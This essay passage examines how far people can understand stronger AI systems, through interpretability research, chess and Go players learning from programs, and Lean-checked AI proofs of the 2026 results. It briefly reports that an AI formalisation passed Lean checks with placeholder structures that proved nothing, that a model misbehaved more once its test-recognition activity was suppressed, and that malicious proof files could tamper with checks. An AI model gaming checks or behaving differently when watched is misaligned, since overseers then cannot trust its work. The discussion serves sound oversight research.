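| One step per hour | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Two steps per hour | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Three steps per hour | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

An answer that comes close at one speed does badly at another, and only the right answer does well at all of them.

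Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five speeds. The network failed when they deleted the parts of the calculation that belonged to those speeds, and did slightly better than before when they deleted everything else. Their work includes all five steps of reverse engineering, and the explanation passes the what-if test.

Park (2026) points out in *Automation Without Understanding* that the researchers could interpret the network only because they recognised Fourier analysis, the mathematics of breaking patterns into waves. Nobody had taught it to the network. A researcher who didn't know Fourier analysis would have had only tables of weights. The explanation also doesn't necessarily apply to other networks. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with a slightly different structure can learn a different method for the same task.

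### How much of a large model people can explain

A large language model has billions of weights and does much more than add. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They built a stand-in for the model from parts called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features led to a given output. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another, equivalent to addition on a ten-hour clock, to get its last digit.

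*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported that its methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, reported that a stand-in for a language model chose the same next word as the original in about half of cases. A year earlier, OpenAI researchers had replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with a reconstruction made of 16 million features. The altered model performed like one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power, so the features missed much of what GPT-4 had learned.

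The prompts were short, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successes capture only a small part of the mechanism, so these numbers don't show that people can explain a quarter or a half of what a model does. Anthropic also said that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. At two hours for each word of output, a person would need 100 working years to explain the 100,000 words an AI agent might write during a long task. AI systems could do most of that work, but then the overseers would have to trust them. The models of late 2026 are also far more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Park judges that interpretability has produced fragments and that there is still no theory of what kind of mathematical object a large model is.

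Researchers disagree about whether a complete explanation is a sensible goal. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a terabyte-sized model may not reduce to anything a person could grasp. In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would work on specific safety problems where it could measure progress. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defending full understanding as the goal.

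The pragmatists can point to uses for partial explanations. Researchers have extracted chess concepts from a network. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found internal activity associated with recognising a test and suppressed it, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. That finding is useful to an overseer, and it did not require explaining the rest of the model. But a partial explanation can also miss the part that matters, as Thompson's wiring diagram did.

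Much of the dispute is about whether a large model mostly reuses a limited stock of ideas, like rotation in the adding network, or relies on more separate adjustments than anyone would have time to read about. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues tried to make the artefact itself easier to understand. They trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. People could then follow some of the circuits, such as one that determines whether a piece of code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The models were less capable for their size, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights.

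## What chess and Go players have learned from stronger machines

Researchers who explain part of a language model often can't tell how much they have missed. Board games are a cleaner test of whether people can learn from something more capable than they are. The best programs beat the best humans, so they are clearly stronger. A move that gives up a winning position is objectively a mistake, so researchers can count a player's mistakes before and after the player studies with a machine.

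Chess also has centuries of written theory, which gives researchers a rough idea of what humans already know. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) still found many human chess concepts in its network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level, and detected human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's playing strength. Some of what makes these programs strong may therefore not match any concept that humans have named.

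### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and humans don't, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They first needed a way to find such ideas without knowing in advance what they were.

For each chess position, every layer of AlphaZero's network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A direction is a list of weights, one for each of the layer's numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a total that measures how much of the concept the position contains.

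To find the weights, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with lines it considers and rejects. Suppose each position produced only three numbers. The preferred line leads to (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 0), and a rejected line leads to (2, 3, 4) and then (3, 2, 5). With weights of (0, 1, 0), the preferred line scores higher at both steps, 5 to 3 and then 6 to 2, so these weights pick out something it has more of. But weights of (0, 0, −1) would also separate the two lines. The researchers therefore compared the preferred line with several rejected ones and had a computer find the weights with the smallest total size that separated them, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

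This produced many candidates, including ideas that players already knew and some that applied to only one position. Two filters removed most of them:

- *Teachability.* The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help it more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
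- *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in human grandmasters' games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts survived filtering, so the experiment can show that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, but not that most of it is. A concept could also count as "novel" because it was missing from a sample of human games, even if some player had once thought of it.

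All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without a name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

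| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still probably not just luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

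The study had no control group of grandmasters who tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time. They call the study a proof of concept.

The players' comments show more about what they understood than their scores do. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it to g5 and retreats it to e3 only after Black attacks it with a pawn. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual count of nine points for six. After this trade, White stands better if Black's pawn has advanced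 but is losing if it hasn't. Anyone who can follow this reasoning passes the what-if test for that position.

In another puzzle based on the same concept, the grandmaster missed AlphaZero's quiet queen move. Afterwards, the player could explain which enemy move it prevented, which pawn it protected and which later advance it prepared, and called the plan "not natural". The player therefore understood the move, but it is much less clear that anyone understood the concept. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common, and they describe the concept only vaguely, as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's position and restrict the other side. Yet the player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. If grasping something means being able to recognise instances of it, as Strevens holds, the player had partly grasped the concept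 even though nobody could state it precisely.

The teaching was also very basic. The players had limited time, and they might have learned more if they could have tried their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would refute them.

### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been able to learn from stronger machines for years. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, who said its play had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. Other developers released superhuman programs over the next year or so, and players could study with them at home.

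In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They measured the quality of each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. If KataGo estimates a 55% chance of winning after its own preferred move and 52% after the human's, the human's move loses three points and scores 97 out of 100. They measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. The earlier that move came, the more novel the game.

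Move quality changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. The rise remained after adjusting for who was playing, so stronger newcomers don't explain it. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before superhuman programs appeared, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves at the same stage of the game. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60 points. That is a small gain for one move, but it could add up over the 30 moves each player makes in a game's first 60.

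Perhaps the players just memorised what the programs recommended. Shin and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways:

- About 40% of the human moves were the same as KataGo's choice. The researchers left these out, and the remaining moves had still improved.
- By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so a memorised sequence is little help. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too.
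- Players gave better replies immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred moves.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database, as if somebody had played them before 2016. Human play after 2016 still looked more novel.

Memorising particular moves can't explain all of this. The improved replies are especially interesting because an opponent's unexpected move tests whether a player can answer a what-if question. But a player might learn from thousands of examples that a certain formation is usually good, and use it in new positions without knowing why it works. A memorised opening might also lead to positions in which good moves are easier to find. The data include the moves but not the reasons for them, so we can't tell from the data how much the players understand.

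They also can't fully separate the programs' influence from anything else that changed around 2016, though a sudden rise after 66 flat years makes the programs by far the most likely cause. Because KataGo rates the moves, players who learned from it or similar programs will score well partly by imitating its style of play. This is a minor worry in Go, since that style wins games.

### A win in 549 moves

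Machines play some chess endgames perfectly, and experts often can't explain the play at all. An endgame tablebase is a computer's complete record of how to play every position with only a few pieces left. To build one, a program starts with every checkmate position and works backwards, finding the positions from which a player can force checkmate in one move, then in two, and so on. In 2018, programmers finished the tables for all positions with up to seven pieces, of which there are more than 400 trillion.

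The longest win in these tables takes 549 moves to checkmate, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). White has a queen and a pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight. After six moves White promotes the pawn to a knight, and the hardest part of the win comes after that. With eight pieces, the physicist Marc Bourzutschky found a position in which White needs 584 moves just to win a piece or otherwise reach a simpler winning position.

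The chess writer Tim Krabbé took five positions from the 549-move win, about a hundred moves apart. They all seemed to him equally far from a win. If anything, Black looked freer after 400 moves than after 200. Krabbé thought that at least a thousand of the two sides' roughly 1,100 moves were ones he could never understand.

People can understand some very long endings. A win with two knights against a pawn can take 115 moves, but Troitsky and Chéron worked out much of the theory by hand, and the tables later confirmed a good deal of it. People have also learned from tables. In the late 1970s Walter Browne, the US champion, tried to win with a queen against a rook within 50 moves while a computer defended perfectly, and failed. After studying the ending, he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. He had learned enough to win, though perfect play would have taken at most 31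 moves.

The 549-move win may contain no idea for humans to grasp. The computer found the moves through a simple procedure that any programmer can understand. Even a much more intelligent creature might find no reason for them, just as it might find no reason why the billionth digit of pi is what it is. If so, the win doesn't meet Vlerick and Boudry's standard for cognitive closure, because the obstacle is in the game and not in the human mind.

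These moves may still have a shorter explanation, even though they were found by exhaustive search. The tables weren't made for teaching, and a system good at explaining chess to people might discover principles that Krabbé missed. Guy Haworth, who compiles endgame records at the University of Reading, has suggested that chess principles might explain some of these extreme wins.

Researchers could train a small network on part of a tablebase and test it on the rest. If it played nearly perfectly while using far less memory than the table, there would be regularities for people to find, although they might still be too complicated to learn. If every attempt needed almost as much memory as the table, the exhaustive-search explanation would be much more plausible. Access to the table doesn't help much on its own. Lichess' *Op1* announces a free tablebase for many eight-piece positions, and anybody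 with 63 tebibytes of storage can download it and look up the best move without learning why it is best.

For overseers, I think the tablebases are less worrying than AlphaZero's deeper layers. There are about 90 times as many positions with eight pieces as with seven, and a game of chess starts with 32. No program can play a whole game by listing every position, so AlphaZero must rely on regularities, and some of those turned out to be teachable. A designer of batteries or power grids can't list every possible design either, and must also rely on regularities. But parts of a design could still come from trying every option for that part, and the only accurate explanation of those parts may be that nothing else worked as well.

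People can at least verify moves they don't understand. If a table lists a position as a win in ten moves, there must be a move that leads to a win in nine, whatever the opponent replies. An independent program can check this for every entry.

### What games leave out

Even a perfect tablebase is correct only under the rules its makers gave it. In tournaments, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and some tables ignore this rule. A player who reached one of the record wins in a tournament would therefore often get a draw. Chess players can spot this mismatch because the rules are short and written down. A similar mismatch would be harder to spot in a system that runs an electricity grid, because nobody has a complete list of what people want from the grid.

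Games also provide reliable answers to learn from. The grandmasters treated AlphaZero's move as the right answer, which is reasonable because AlphaZero wins. Overseers can't assume that an AI system's design is right, because that is what they are checking. Even with reliable answers to learn from, four of the world's best players missed 27 of the 51 puzzles after their lessons. Schut and colleagues had chosen positions that were likely to be hard. Judging a proposed move may also be easier than finding it, and overseers mostly judge proposals, but the study didn't test whether judging is easier.

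AlphaZero's training rewarded it for winning games, not for persuading people, so it had no incentive to mislead the grandmasters who studied its play. The lines they studied came from the same search it uses to choose its moves. Many other AI systems learn partly from human approval, which can reward explanations that merely sound right. A chess player with a dishonest teacher would probably find out by losing games, but people who accept a misleading explanation of a new power grid might not find out until the grid fails.

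## Mathematical proofs that were checked before they were understood

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves trusted that the moves were good. Nobody has to trust the author of a mathematical proof, because a computer can check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. A proof from a dishonest AI system is therefore as reliable as the same proof from an honest one. During 2026, AI systems proved famous theorems faster than people could read the proofs, so we can now see how long people take to understand a proof after it has been verified.

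### How a proof assistant works

To prove in the proof assistant Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first writes a formal statement: for all whole numbers a and b, if a is even and b is even, then a + b is even. "Even" also has a formal definition: a number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. The formal proof takes the k for which a = k + k and the m for which b = m + m, gives k + m as the number that makes a + b even, and cites the rules of arithmetic that turn (k + k) + (m + m) into (k + m) + (k + m).

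A small program called the kernel checks the proof. For each step it confirms that the cited rule exists, that the step applies it correctly, and that the result is what the next step needs. Each cited rule has a proof of its own that the kernel has already checked, and so on down to a few axioms. The software that people or AI systems use to *find* the proof can be full of mistakes, because the kernel still checks whatever it produces.

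A kernel can also have bugs. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the usual precaution is to run the same proof through several kernels written in different programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

People still have to check some things themselves. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three that a kernel doesn't cover. A file can declare an extra axiom, which assumes something instead of proving it. It can also contain a "sorry", Lean's marker for a step to be filled in later, and anything that depends on that step is also unproven. These two are easy to find because Lean can list everything a theorem depends on.

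The third is harder to automate. Somebody has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Fermat's last theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the person typing it in forgets to exclude zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and the kernel will correctly accept a disproof of a statement that isn't Fermat's. Lean also has conventions that surprise newcomers, such as that dividing by zero gives zero, and so does 3 − 5 in the natural numbers.

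AI systems can exploit this kind of gap without anyone intending it. Park describes an automated attempt to formalise one of the proofs discussed below. Lean's library lacked the number theory the proof needed, so the system substituted placeholder structures that passed the checks but proved nothing.

A theorem usually takes only a few lines to state, and experts agree on what those lines should mean. Few goals outside mathematics are that exact, which is why there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for electricity grids.

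Until recently people wrote formal proofs by hand, which was slow. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at Bonn, says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks to formalise, even when the library of formalised mathematics already contains all the concepts. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked people who worked on formalisation to check a proof of his, because nobody else knew the area well enough. Half a year later they had confirmed it. Scholze wrote afterwards that he hadn't understood why his own argument worked until he saw what formalising it involved. A person who writes a formal proof has to understand each step well enough to write it, but when an AI system writes the proof, nobody has to understand any of it.

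### "Simon says"

Mathematicians had a version of this argument in the 1970s. By the four-colour theorem, any map on a flat surface can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They first showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that none of these arrangements can occur in the smallest map that needs a fifth colour.

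The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. Traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through the whole proof and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part, so belief in the theorem rested partly on empirical evidence that the computer was reliable.

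Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then starts announcing results whose proofs he says are too long to include but that he has verified himself. The other Martians can reconstruct some of these proofs but not others. They respect Simon so much that they accept all the results anyway, under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, and differs only in that we have good grounds for trusting computers.

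Proof assistants have given people much better grounds for believing computer-assisted proofs. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, so people can now rely on the proof assistant's kernel instead of the programs that Appel and Haken wrote. The kernel is a small program that checks each step of a proof. Anyone can inspect or rewrite it, and it contains nothing specific to maps. If an AI system announced a theorem and there were no kernel to check the proof, we would have to accept the theorem on authority, like the Martians in Thomas Tymoczko's thought experiment, who accept results on the word of a brilliant mathematician.

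But Gonthier's work didn't make the theorem easier to understand. Mathematicians had cut the list of arrangements to 633 in the 1990s, which was still far too many to work through by hand.

### Three proofs that people soon understood

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and came to believe that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+c) such pairs, where c is a positive constant.

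Erdős's own best arrangement was a square grid, rescaled so that a distance shared by many pairs of points becomes one unit. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², every point away from the edges has 16 others at distance √65. Multiplying 65, which is 5 × 13, by another suitable prime doubles the count. At distance √1105, where 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, each such point has 32 others. But longer distances require a bigger grid, so the gain is small.

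The grid point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi. The prime 5 is suitable because it factors in this number system as (2 + i)(2 − i). Erdős kept to this system and used more and more primes. The AI's construction keeps the set of primes fixed and moves to larger and larger number systems, chosen so that each of those primes splits into more and more factors. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post by the Fields medallist Terence Tao on his blog *What's new*, describes the two constructions as opposite ends of a continuum. Another AI system, Mythos, had found a construction in between. Tao remarks that somebody could easily have found that one first and then refined it into OpenAI's.

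Nine mathematicians, who had seen the proof before the announcement, published a companion paper the same day. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a complete proof in a few pages. They made two main simplifications:

- The AI used a large enough collection of primes and had to balance their number against another quantity. The mathematicians used a single prime, such as 101. Will Sawin thought of this after reading the AI's proof.
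- The AI built its number systems in steps of degree three. Steps of degree two work as well and are a bit simpler to write down.

Alon and colleagues clearly passed the what-if test for understanding the proof. Sawin could explain why the most natural generalisation of Erdős's grid gives no hint that larger number systems would help, and why the new method runs into serious trouble with unit distances in three dimensions. The proof in the companion paper barely improves on Erdős's result, since its c is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. By early July, the best known value of c was about 0.036, according to What's new.

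The checking went quickly partly because the argument was short. Victor Wang, one of the nine, says people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer. Another, Timothy Gowers, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. He guesses that this proof needs only a short set, beginning with "look for a counterexample". Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves, in about the time they spent on the AI's proof, if they had had any reason to try. If Wood is right, the capability gap here was small, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen with a large gap.

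People checked the proof before machines did. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a formal proof in 14,831 lines of Lean, and a second team's proof has roughly 33,000 lines. Both assume two older theorems without proving them.

In October OpenAI also released a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, as one of hundreds of results. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function of complex numbers, now called the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. He proposed that apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has real part ½. The weaker form, called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is that the real parts are all below some fixed number smaller than 1. A few weeks after the release, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda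 não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. He also said that OpenAI's papers on the subject were so badly written that any journal would have rejected them at once.

An expert's half page presumably relies on a lot of knowledge that the 49 pages spell out, so a beginner wouldn't save 99% of the effort. But Radziwiłł could hardly have cut so much without knowing which idea makes the proof work.

A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in early November, on the third day of a run. The conjecture is about yes-or-no questions that a computer answers by looking up parts of its input. The theorem is that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer them with exponentially fewer look-ups than an ordinary one. The proof has a Lean certificate. Before the end of the month, Scott Aaronson, one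 of the two people who made the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

### Seventeen million lines

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had made progress on the full Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros that matter lie where Riemann said they do, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, two mathematicians at the company, studied the proof and wrote a concise note for experts. Claude also produced a version of the proof in Lean.

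On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis and a more general one. He posted a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but this time no concise proof to read. The Lean code is probably longer than all the Lean people have ever written, according to Understanding AI.

The theorem limits how far the count of primes can differ from a standard formula. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of the first trillion whole numbers, where the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error up to x is less than √x × ln x / (8π). For a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million, and it now also holds for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

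The checkers took about a day to establish that the proof was correct. They began with the statement of the theorem, which people had written and added to Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, before Claude's proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that work. The theorem states that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, whereas a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

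A short statement can still be wrong if one of its definitions is wrong. Loeffler and Stoll had used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, which would have been hard if they had defined the zeta function and its relatives incorrectly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also tested the statement by using Alpöge's theorem to prove another statement known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

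HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes the rest of Sutherland's work. He compiled every file without errors and confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent checkers accepted it, nanoda in just under 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. A third, lean4lean, stopped at five of the 175,187 files because they exceeded a step limit, but passed them after Sutherland raised the limit.

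On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the statement and describes two precautions that would also matter if the author were untrustworthy. Lean files can run programs while they compile, so in theory a malicious file could tamper with the check. The communities therefore exported the finished proof to a format that can't run programs and checked that version. They also used two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

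### What Alpöge could and couldn't explain

Alpöge says he doesn't understand the whole argument. In the note, he says he is presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". In a footnote, he adds that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*).

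He could explain where the idea came from. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. He had to show that certain equations don't have too many solutions, so Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, just as (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. So if it is zero m times over at each of N solutions, then N × m ≤ d, and N is at most d/m.

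Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to being zero many times over. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute by chaining transformations called theta lifts. According to the note quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude suggested using a chain of √X links for a sum over the primes up to X. Alpöge expected this line of the note to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

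So in November he knew the argument in outline but couldn't vouch for all of it. He also expected it to become much simpler, "likely immediately". He had said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but admitted on 23 November that the number was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him on the code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles."

He was right about the simplification. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions that prove the same results. As Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports, one is meant to be readable and the other to be compact. By the next day Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had finished running checkers on the compact version and had found no errors. A person reading for 2,000 hours a year would need this long:

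| Version | Lines of Lean | At 10 seconds a line | At 1 minute a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17,374,215 | 24 years | 145 years |
| Readable, 25 November | About 300,000 | 5 months | 2.5 years |
| Compact, 25 November | About 76,000 | 5 weeks | 7.5 months |

Ten seconds is enough to read a line of code but usually not to work out why it is there. The compact version may well take longer per line than the readable one.

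The proof's length as ordinary mathematics is hard to estimate. Computational Complexity (2026) explains the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. If the factor were ten, the compact version would correspond to 7,600 lines of text, or about 170 pages. A journal article could be shorter because it can cite known theorems. The Lean code has to prove everything that Mathlib doesn't already contain, and the mathematician Filippo Nuccio says the code seems to include practically all the number theory of the past 50 years.

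Rubinstein is also trying to explain the argument, with help from several AI systems. The second version of his guide, from 22 November, has 265 pages, and a central step depends on 13 assumptions that the guide doesn't prove. He has since set out the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One of the argument's main ideas is to construct objects that must be highly divisible and yet can't be very large. These requirements conflict. In the simplest case, a positive whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ can't be smaller than 2¹⁰⁰. High divisibility seems to play the role that repeated zeros played for Stepanov.

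Other people have published much longer expositions, one of 1,687 pages and one of 1,155. AI systems wrote a large part of both, and by the start of December nobody had reviewed either in full. The longer one is about as long as the compact code it explains, which would fill about 1,700 pages at 45 lines a page. Around the same time, a team at the University of Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform to turn the code into an article. Slijepčević says in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that the article also gives the proof a much clearer logical structure.

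On 29 November Axiom Math, which builds AI systems for mathematics, announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions, taking three results from the literature as given. Extending a proof is normally a good sign that somebody understands it, but an AI system could have produced this extension without any person knowing why it works.

After two weeks, people had a central idea, an outline and several long drafts, but they understood the proof far less well than Sawin understood the unit distance argument on the day it was announced. Nobody has yet suggested how long a set of hints the Riemann proof would need.

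There is also a human attempt. A specialist can read it and discuss its ideas with the author, but can't yet say whether it is correct. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. It aims to prove the generalised hypothesis, and Vakil says no AI was involved. Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, has spent months examining it, and Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

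### Is an unreadable proof worth having?

Hundreds of papers prove their results assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Those results became theorems when Alpöge's proof passed its checks, whether or not anybody understood why the hypothesis is true. Similarly, an overseer who needs to know that a cipher is secure might be satisfied with a checked proof that nobody understands.

Almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and most mathematicians hoped that a proof would bring ideas they could use elsewhere. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford said, as Hindustan Times reports. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." He compared Alpöge to someone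 in a library of every possible book who finds the volume with the proof and takes it off the shelf.

Several mathematicians had already answered a hypothetical version of the question before November. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises interviews in which they were asked how they would feel if an AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean accepted but no human could understand. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin said that 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unreadable Lean would not be a proof for him. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, said that such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, and that people could then break it up and study it piece by piece.

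Ellenberg is talking about what he personally wants from a proof, and de Moura about what the field would gain, so they may agree about the facts. Mathematicians do seem to differ on whether they will find an explanation if they wait and work at it.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto says people might fail to understand a proof because it is badly explained or because it is so complicated that nobody could get through it in a lifetime. Many mathematicians would try to decipher a badly explained proof, and AI could help them. A proof too complicated to get through would make people surer of something they already believed but wouldn't change their working lives much.

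So far the proofs of 2026 look badly explained. One was cut from 49 pages to half a page, and another lost 99.6% of its length in five days. A search that tries many approaches has no particular reason to end with a short argument, so much of the length may be unnecessary. But we shouldn't expect this every time. The four-colour theorem has had 50 years of attention from people who want to simplify its proof, and Tao says it still has no conceptually clear one. He uses it as an example of how solving a problem doesn't always bring a clear explanation.

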